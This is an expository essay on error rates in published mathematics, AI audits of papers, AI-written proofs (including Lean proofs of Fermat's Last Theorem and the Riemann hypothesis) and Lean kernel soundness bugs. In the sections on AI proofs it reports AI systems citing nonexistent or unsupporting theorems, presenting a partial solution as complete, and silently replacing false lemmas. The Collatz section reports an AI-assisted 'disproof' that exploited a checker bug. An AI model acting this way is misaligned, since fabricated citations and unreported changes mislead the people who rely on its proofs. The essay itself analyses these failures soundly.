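A study of the whole literature avoids some of these problems because it can compare the number of corrections with the total number of papers. Joseph Grcar's *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature* (2013) measured the share of papers for which journals had published errata or corrigenda, though Grcar says that few errors are reported this way. Lamport describes it as the only paper with relevant data that he could find.

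A correction appears only if someone notices the error and reports it, and a journal agrees to print the correction. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, accused some good journals of ignoring serious errors or obstructing corrections. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, gives a milder account in which the paper stays unchanged and specialists know the correction as folklore.

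The share of papers that are corrected could be much lower than the share with serious errors. Suppose readers notice 30% of serious errors and journals correct 20% of those. Only 6% of serious errors would then lead to a correction, so a correction rate of 1% would mean that about 17% of papers had a serious error. The 30% and 20% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures.

Delays in correcting papers also lower the count of known errors. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives two examples from the *Annals*. A 1994 paper gave the wrong answer in dimension four to the Busemann–Petty problem, which asks whether a symmetric convex body must have a smaller volume than another if every slice through its centre is smaller than the other's corresponding slice. A paper with the right answer followed in 1999. In the second example, a 2004 paper had a false main result. A counterexample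 appeared in 2006, but the paper was not retracted until 2023, so a survey of corrections in 2022 would have counted it as sound.

The correction rate is a lower bound only on the share of papers with any error. It could in principle be higher than the rate of false theorems, because many corrigenda fix harmless slips.

### AI audits of the literature

AI models can look for errors that nobody has reported. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers, such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations. A second pass removed doubtful findings and marked the remaining ones that might affect a paper's results or mislead its readers.

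Researchers at MathArena, a platform for testing AI models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of preprints and search for counterexamples to them. Tim Gehrunger, one of the team, describes this work in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician in Guadalajara, ran a small check of published papers in his own fields and examined every flagged problem himself.

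The largest audit, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, came in December 2026. It is a collection of thousands of papers, most of them preprints, that AI has translated into Lean (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*, 2026). The system recorded a "refuted key result" when the formal version of an important claim turned out to be false. It did so for 1,109 papers, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report.

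| Audit | Sample | Papers with a serious flag | Flags that people checked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 random papers from three venues | 24% to 36%, depending on the venue | 316, from 60 papers | 17% |
| MathArena | 656 preprints, January 2025 to July 2026 | 6% | No figure given | No figure given |
| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen published papers | 5 papers | All 5 | None |
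| *Formal Papers* | 27,939 papers | 4% | None systematically | Unknown |

The machine-learning audit has the best human check. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the system caught 60% of them. If 83% of flagged mistakes were real and the system caught 60% of real mistakes throughout the sample, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.4 mistakes per paper. But real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, and the 60 papers that people checked all had at least one potentially serious flag. Only 54% of the flagged mistakes concerned mathematics or formulas, and many of those were typos, so these figures don't measure how often theorems are false.

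The 17% may also be too low for mathematical flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. A panel judged 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. The systems and judging rules differed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 17%, but they are a reason to distrust any proof audit that nobody has checked by hand.

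AI verifiers also miss many errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two of them on mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected an error. The verifiers missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts. They also raised several other objections per paper, which are hard to score because some may be real errors that the authors never noticed.

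MathArena's audit comes closest to measuring how often main theorems are false, though its papers were preprints that may not have been peer reviewed. The model found no counterexample in 36% of them. In 28% it found only an edge case, where the intended meaning was clear but the literal statement failed. It reported an error with a simple repair in 30%, and an error that required reworking a central claim in 6%. The share of papers with a false main theorem is therefore 64% if every literal failure counts, and 6% if only major errors count. The search could not detect a bad proof of a true theorem.

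In 137 preprints from August and September 2026, the share with major errors fell to 1.5%. That is only two papers, but the earlier rate would imply eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case the error rate fell less than it appears to have.

The flags in *Formal Papers* are the hardest to interpret. One concerns a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a loss function attains its minimum. The AI gave an example in which the loss approaches 0 without reaching it, then added a condition and repaired the proof. Scholze's notes had a very similar fault. But a refutation applies to the formal statement, and Google DeepMind warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the original ones. The system labels its records as reviewed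 by AI agents, with the original authors not yet contacted.

Mistranslation could easily account for many of the 1,109. Browning and colleagues ran AI audits on their 50 hand-written statements, which people had already reviewed in depth, and found mistakes in 11 (22%). That rate is more than five times the 4% of papers in *Formal Papers* with a refuted result. The comparison is loose, because not every mistranslation makes a theorem false. But nobody can call the 4% an error rate for mathematics until people have checked a random sample of the refutations.

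### What a run of successes can show

Formalization could provide a cleaner estimate if people applied it to a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of published main theorems are false and that somebody tests n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n turn out to be true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

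p ≈ 3/n.

Finding no failures in 100 theorems would put the failure rate below about 3%, and finding none in 300 would put it below 1%.

The *Annals* theorems are the best available test. By 2 October 2026, 40 of the 50 had accepted formal proofs, submitted by various groups, most of which used AI systems. With n = 40 the rule gives an upper bound of 7.5%, but these data violate nearly every condition it requires.

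The sample was not random, because Browning and colleagues began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. They covered 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics, 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations, and none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. They also found that authors in some areas rely on unstated conventions, and errors may be more common in those areas.

The rule also leaves out the other ten theorems. Any false theorem would be among them, since nobody could prove it formally. Most likely all ten are true and just hard to formalize, but on these data alone the failure rate among the 50 could be anything from 0 to 20%. The team had also corrected the statements before anyone tried to prove them. If the theorems were judged as printed, at least seven would fail.

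Errors in different papers are not always independent. Among Bergman's first 51 reviews, Lamport found eight papers with incorrect results, and two of those were wrong because they relied on two other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. When errors spread like this, a sample of 40 papers gives less information about the error rate than 40 independent trials would.

Finally, a run of successful formalizations puts an upper limit on how often theorems are false, but not on how often their written proofs are wrong, because the formal argument may differ from the written one, as it did in Flyspeck. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system can also change an argument while translating it.

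The seven formalized theorems in the first table are a still weaker basis for an estimate. Their formalizers chose them for fame, doubt or convenience. Even if they had been a random sample, seven successes would only put the failure rate below 35%. (The rule gives 43%, because the approximation is poor when n is small.)

### Why theorems outlive their proofs

In Bergman's reviews, 17 of the 28 papers with serious errors had no incorrect result, so in about 60% of the cases only the proof had failed. This gives a rough idea of how often a theorem with a bad proof is still true. Paulson gives an older example from Newton's *Principia*. While formalizing parts of it, his student Jacques Fleuriot found a step that is invalid in the modern theory of infinitesimals, but he reached Newton's conclusion another way. Theorems can seem to hold more often than they do, because people often add a condition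 to a theorem and then say that it held, but Newton's result and the Kepler conjecture needed no added condition.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis offered a social explanation in 1979. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate their argument that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after reading, criticizing and generalizing it and absorbing it into their work. A false theorem that many people use will eventually conflict with something else they know. Specialists in crystalline cohomology made this argument when Roby's lemma failed. It explains fairly well why theorems survive, because using a result tests the result but not its proof.

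The social process of checking proofs can be very slow, and it works only on results that people pay attention to. Voevodsky kept believing his false theorem for fifteen years after Simpson's counterexample. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof gains credibility from the people who discuss it, and they used this thesis against program verification. Yet hardly anyone has read the seL4 or CompCert proofs for pleasure, and the verified code has held up very well.

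William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of people who share a way of thinking, and that its reliability comes more from careful thought about ideas than from checking formal arguments. On this view, a written proof is an incomplete record of what its author understands. If a step fails, the author can usually replace it, as Tao did by changing a few numbers. *Epistemic Value of Proof* defends the related position that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value for knowledge.

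Mathematicians can feel they understand a proof when they don't, as happened to Kapranov and Voevodsky and to the experts who accepted Scholze's false proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture. Even when experts do understand, outsiders who have only the paper may not. The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes a passage from Grcar's article about "gray areas", where experts know that proofs are incomplete or partly wrong and also know which results they can safely use.

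In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians can get informal proofs right so often. On the usual view, a proof is correct if there is a corresponding formal derivation, but derivations are long and fragile, and informal proofs look nothing like them. Avigad argues that mathematical practice has ways of meeting the formal standard reliably and robustly.

If mathematicians can repair most errors, then most proofs could contain an error and yet few would be beyond repair. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that mathematicians can repair 95% of wrong steps. Each step then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong beyond repair, and the chance that the whole proof has no such step is about 95%.

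This calculation depends entirely on the 95% figure, and a critic of Avigad can ask where it comes from. Repairing a proof often requires new mathematics. Filling the polygon gap took 13 lemmas, and the error in Roby's lemma mattered so little because Berthelot and Ogus had already found another proof. Perhaps the robustness comes from the community rather than the proof, in which case a paper that nobody revisits gets no benefit.

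Repairing a proof also requires that the theorem be true. Mathematicians usually try examples and special cases before they attempt a proof, so the statement has already passed some tests that do not depend on the argument. Designers of protocols and encryption schemes test their work too, but they set out to prove whatever their design requires, and an attacker needs only one exception. This is probably why so many of the fatal errors are in computer science. The OCB2 proof, for example, could not be repaired because the scheme was insecure.

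## AI-generated proofs, from Fermat to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can often repair a broken proof because somebody understands the idea behind it. In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them, so there may not be anyone who understands a given proof. How much people have to check depends on what the AI delivers. If it writes an informal proof, readers have to judge every step. If it formalizes a theorem that people proved long ago, a kernel checks the steps, but hardly anyone doubted the result. If it delivers a new formal proof, a kernel can check the steps even when no person has followed the argument.

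### Ten problems and thirty referees

First Proof, a project led by research mathematicians, tests informal AI proofs. Its contributors set problems that they have solved but not published, so an AI system cannot look up the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten such problems. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and several leading models had solved none of them in an April trial. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. In June, thirty specialists met at Harvard to grade the solutions without knowing which system had produced each one.

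The editors gave each solution one of four verdicts. "Minor revisions" covered correct proofs with bad citations and proofs with errors that a referee would trust a specialist to fix without a second review. "Major revisions" meant the strategy might work but needed substantial repair.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
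| UCLA's system | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton's system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil, which has several commercial models check and improve one another's answers, did best, with six acceptable solutions. It returned nothing on the sixth problem because of a technical fault. Two other systems solved that problem, which is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the top score at "six or seven". Princeton's team reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its runs, so its score may understate what its model could do.

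Together the systems solved seven of the ten problems. According to Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In one exception, ProofCouncil solved a problem about a randomly evolving system by a route that the human authors had not used, and proved a stronger intermediate result than they had.

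These scores were out of date within four months. First Proof (2026) reported in October that, in the next round, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The organizers also began to deduct marks for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it incorrectly. *Siege*, Anthropic's entry, left five blank and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every solution it submitted. An informal AI proof can therefore be nearly as good as a specialist's or almost worthless, depending on the system.

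### How the errors compare with human ones

In the June test, referees repeatedly complained that the solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hard ones. Judging by the editors' summaries, seven of the 22 solutions that fell short relied at a decisive point on a source that did not support the claim.

The plainest case involved a problem by Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, one of Guth's own. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the answer followed easily. Princeton's system made a more ordinary mistake on the same problem, asserting two false inequalities on the first page of its proof. Doubling every side of both boxes multiplies the left-hand sides by 16 and the right-hand sides by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

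Another error was much harder to spot. To solve the problem about the randomly evolving system, ChatGPT had to prove that the system has at most one stationary distribution, meaning a pattern of probabilities that does not change over time. It cited a theorem as if it held from every starting point, but the theorem holds only from almost every one. The excluded starting points have probability zero under the known stationary distribution, but a second stationary distribution could lie entirely within them, so the theorem did not rule one out. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

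People make similar mistakes. Voevodsky relied on a false lemma for years, and Hales's Lemma 16.7 cited a theorem that existed but did not directly give the bound he needed. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose. His view that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof lasted only a few months, but the point about reputation still matters for refereeing. Referees read a trusted specialist's paper less closely, and they tend to take careful detail as a sign of a careful author. Neither habit is safe with an AI proof, but their habit of going straight to the step where the difficulty must lie works very well.

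Four of the 22 solutions were openly incomplete rather than deceptive, and a fifth began as a partial solution but continued as if it were complete.

These results don't allow a fair comparison of error rates, because the AI systems had one attempt and one day, whereas the contributors had spent up to several months on their problems and a referee had checked their proofs before the test. It would be better to compare the AI proofs with human first drafts, but hardly anybody collects those.

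On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems without a panel of referees. Within four days, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. That is about 2% of the papers, counting only the faults found so far. Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), adds that the three papers were withdrawn because of a sign error and that none of them had come with Lean code.

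### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written between 7 and 17 August. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition of Wiles's argument and is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib. For comparison, Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that his Kepler project took about 20 work-years to produce 500,000 lines.

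Dozens of copies of Claude worked on the proof. Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after the researchers moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. A copy could pick a statement, prove it, and leave the result for others to use. Claude proved 30,300 intermediate theorems this way, and the final proof used 29,500 of them. Human guidance was limited to occasional remarks about what to do next.

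Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's claim. Buzzard also checked the proof himself. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had first isolated the code, because Lean files can run programs while they compile, and an AI-written file could in theory delete everything on the machine.

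Anthropic reports no specific error in the human literature. This is mildly reassuring about Wiles's argument, which specialists had already checked, simplified and taught for thirty years, but it is weaker evidence than if people had done the formalizing. When Buzzard's collaborators got stuck on a lemma about divided powers, they reported the problem publicly. An AI agent that encounters a false lemma can prove a corrected version and move on, and the only trace may be a few lines among 13 million. Checking the textbooks would then mean comparing them with the formal statements one by one. Buzzard expects such techniques to root out errors in published mathematics, but that will require AI systems that report departures from the source as well as finished proofs.

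### The Riemann hypothesis

For the Riemann hypothesis there was no earlier proof to follow. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can be from its predicted value.

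Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, together with a proof of the generalized hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was a four-page note but no paper for referees to review. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

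| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

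The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only logical steps, so no hidden program in Alpöge's files could interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner had just written one of the two, after a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026).

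Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the proof in its first two days with the help of an AI coding tool. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on the standard axioms. An independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that those theorems rely on.

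On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, with exactly the same five theorem statements. Because it is a rewriting of the first proof, it added little to the case that the hypothesis is true, but it made checking far easier. Rubinstein ran it through a particularly strict comparison and six kernels in five hours.

It also made the proof short enough that people can imagine studying it. At a line a second, with no breaks, reading the original would take 197 days. The short version would take about 21 hours and is shorter than the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. More than 99% of the original was evidently unnecessary, so readers can infer very little about the depth of an AI proof's ideas from its length.

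### Proofs of the wrong statement

This checking is useful only if the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel cannot detect a misformalization, but some misformalizations do no harm because they are false and so cannot be proved. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The dangerous misformalizations are weaker than the intended theorem, because they can have valid proofs that do not establish it.

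Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for both kinds of fault in five datasets of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their automated checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these datasets, which contain about 10,000 problems. For 398 of the warnings, the software certified a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory conditions. These numbers do not give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. About half of the certified faults seem to come from one dataset, which asserted statements as axioms that a prover could cite without proof.

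An example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, shows how a small slip can make a theorem trivial. A sequence has period N if moving N places along always gives the same symbol. The sequence ABABAB…, for instance, has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, and its least period is 2. To express that N is the least period, the formal version required that no smaller number N′ be a period:

for every N′ < N, N′ is not a period.

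But N′ can be 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence. For ABABAB…, even the correct answer of 2 fails the condition. No sequence can satisfy the condition for a positive N, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. A prover can therefore "solve" the problem without any combinatorics, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

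Faults in problem statements can raise or lower an AI system's score. After the team corrected 20 impossible problems, two provers that had solved none of them solved some: one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores.

Even experts can misjudge a formal statement. The audit criticizes a translation of a textbook linear algebra exercise for omitting an "essential" condition, that the space has finite dimension. The result holds without that condition, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms imply. The translation is therefore more general than the original, but not false. AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute for experts. On a set of 92 difficult problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

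### Old definitions and new ones

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe from this problem. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described Mathlib's formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, sixteen months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. It requires that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Loeffler and Stoll also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would probably have failed if the definition of the zeta function were wrong.

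A new theorem often lacks these protections. Its author may have to define new objects, and if an AI writes both the definitions and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Even some famous problems need extensive new material. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

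Buzzard also discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom produced with AI. The theorem is essentially a list of all the groups from which every finite group is built, and stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But it is no evidence against a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

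The papers in OpenAI's October release vary widely in how well their Lean code matches their main theorems. One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result since superseded by the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's zeta function. But Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

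Such mistakes could spread as people build on AI-written libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly will probably cause lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition deep in a library would affect every theorem that uses it.

### Certainty without understanding

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He holds that he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Ordinary mathematics does not meet that standard either. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and one of Greiffenhagen's referees believed half a paper because it was plausible. The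 authority behind a Lean proof can at least be challenged, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

The objection is therefore a weak reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, but it is much stronger as an account of what mathematicians still lack. Buzzard told Fortune that people understand a piece of mathematics when it fits in their heads and they can rebuild it from its central idea. Rubinstein has been trying to write an explanation of the new proof in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November deduced the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduced to thirteen further claims without proving any of them outright. The Lean proof shows that the argument can be completed, but a mathematician who wanted to extend it to other functions would need to know which steps carry over and why.

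Human readers also notice faults of scholarship and explanation that a kernel cannot detect. Several AI solutions in the June test followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, and two of them did not cite it. One referee described a correct solution to another problem as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". But an AI-generated proof can still teach people something. ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about the randomly evolving system impressed its referees because they could follow its new idea.

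Understanding a theorem also gives some protection against misformalization, because people who know why it is hard will be suspicious of an easy proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved number 124 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial. Mathematicians could settle what the Riemann hypothesis means without understanding its proof, but when a new theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, they may have to understand much of the proof before they can be sure what it proves.

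## The false Collatz disproof of 2026 and faults in proof assistants

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof largely because several independent programs had checked it. Four months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had made with the help of AI. Kumar had co-written a verified proof checker called Candle. His disproof contained no unproved placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda accepted it.

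The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule for positive whole numbers: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't. A real disproof would have to show that some number never reaches 1, because its sequence either grows forever or enters a loop that doesn't include 1. Kumar's file instead exploited a fault in the kernel that allows any statement to be proved, so the same fault could have been used to prove the conjecture just as easily.

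### How two checkers accepted it

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The corrected version came out the same day.

The fault was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, can consist of a person and a list of the family trees of that person's children. This type is nested because family trees appear inside another type, the list. Lean's kernel rewrites such a declaration in a simpler form before checking it. Some arguments could drop out during the rewriting and go unchecked, so a declaration could pass even if those arguments were nonsense. De Moura calls this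 a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

People who write Lean in the usual way would not have run into the problem. Their work first goes through the elaborator, which fills in the logical detail and does check those arguments. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, in which a program builds declarations and passes them directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, and because Lean's design depends on the kernel being safe whatever it receives.

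Nanoda did not have this fault, because it checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file had passed an older version of nanoda because, in the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, the file contained an expression that the older version wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code.

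Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The blog post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes the disproof as a deliberate and "cheeky" part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle. Anyone, including Claude, could find the trick by reviewing the file.

### Faults before and after

Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, partly because of what *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes as periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, caused by interactions among its many features. A search by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 seemed to support their choice, finding seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

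Lean's advantage looked smaller by August. Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have interfered in more direct ways. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, which led to six further fixes. According to Lean's later release notes, some of the summer's bugs could make the kernel accept an invalid proof even when the proof was exported and rechecked outside the system that built it. At least some of these bugs must already have existed in March, so the earlier result shows only that one model did not find them.

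A fault outside the kernel can be just as embarrassing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem. The security firm had used GPT-5.6 to find the bug, which was in a low-level function for handling text and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Until about ten years ago, Isabelle accepted certain circular definitions that made a statement equivalent to its own negation. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) traces a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handled pattern matching in recursive functions. He writes that Isabelle has had few bugs, but more than HOL Light or HOL4.

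### Honest proofs

None of these bugs seems to have invalidated a formal proof written in good faith. For that to happen, the author would have to make a mistake in the argument, and the faulty proof would have to happen to contain exactly the odd construction that the kernel mishandles. The Collatz fault and the mistakes that Selsam found were reachable only through metaprogramming, so ordinary users were unlikely to encounter them.

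There is also direct evidence for Lean. In October 2026, de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche, a new kernel with a proof of its own soundness, had checked all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines. A Mathlib proof that depended on a fault in the official kernel should have failed this check. The evidence for older systems is weaker because few people recheck old proofs with a different program.

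In a November post on the Xena blog, Buzzard rejected two opposite reactions to the Lean code in OpenAI's October release of papers. One was that papers with such code are definitely correct, and the other was that Lean checks mean very little because the kernel had a bug and AI systems cheat. For a proof that people wrote in good faith, a soundness bug is a much smaller worry than a wrong definition or unproved code, both of which have caused failures in verified software.

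### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson blames the Collatz bug on a design that puts too much in the kernel. He would instead assume a few simple axioms and derive everything else from them, which he calls "honest toil" after a remark by Bertrand Russell.

The even numbers show the difference. An inductive definition says that 0 is even, that n + 2 is even whenever n is, and that nothing else is even. In Lean the user declares this, and the kernel checks the form of the declaration and supplies a principle of induction to go with it. If the kernel misses a problem in the declaration, the principle may be false, and every later proof can use it. In Isabelle or HOL Light, the definition becomes an operation on sets:

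F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n is in X}

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, and so on. The even numbers are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Software outside the kernel proves from the axioms that this set exists and that induction works for it. If the software makes a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message instead of a false induction principle.

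This approach keeps the kernel small. In *HOL Light*, pqnelson counts about 396 lines in HOL Light's kernel as of 2016, excluding blank lines and comments. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's kernel has about 20,000 lines, some fifty times as many. The comparison is rough because van Doorn was unsure of the number, the two kernels are written in different programming languages, and it isn't clear exactly which code belongs to Lean's kernel.

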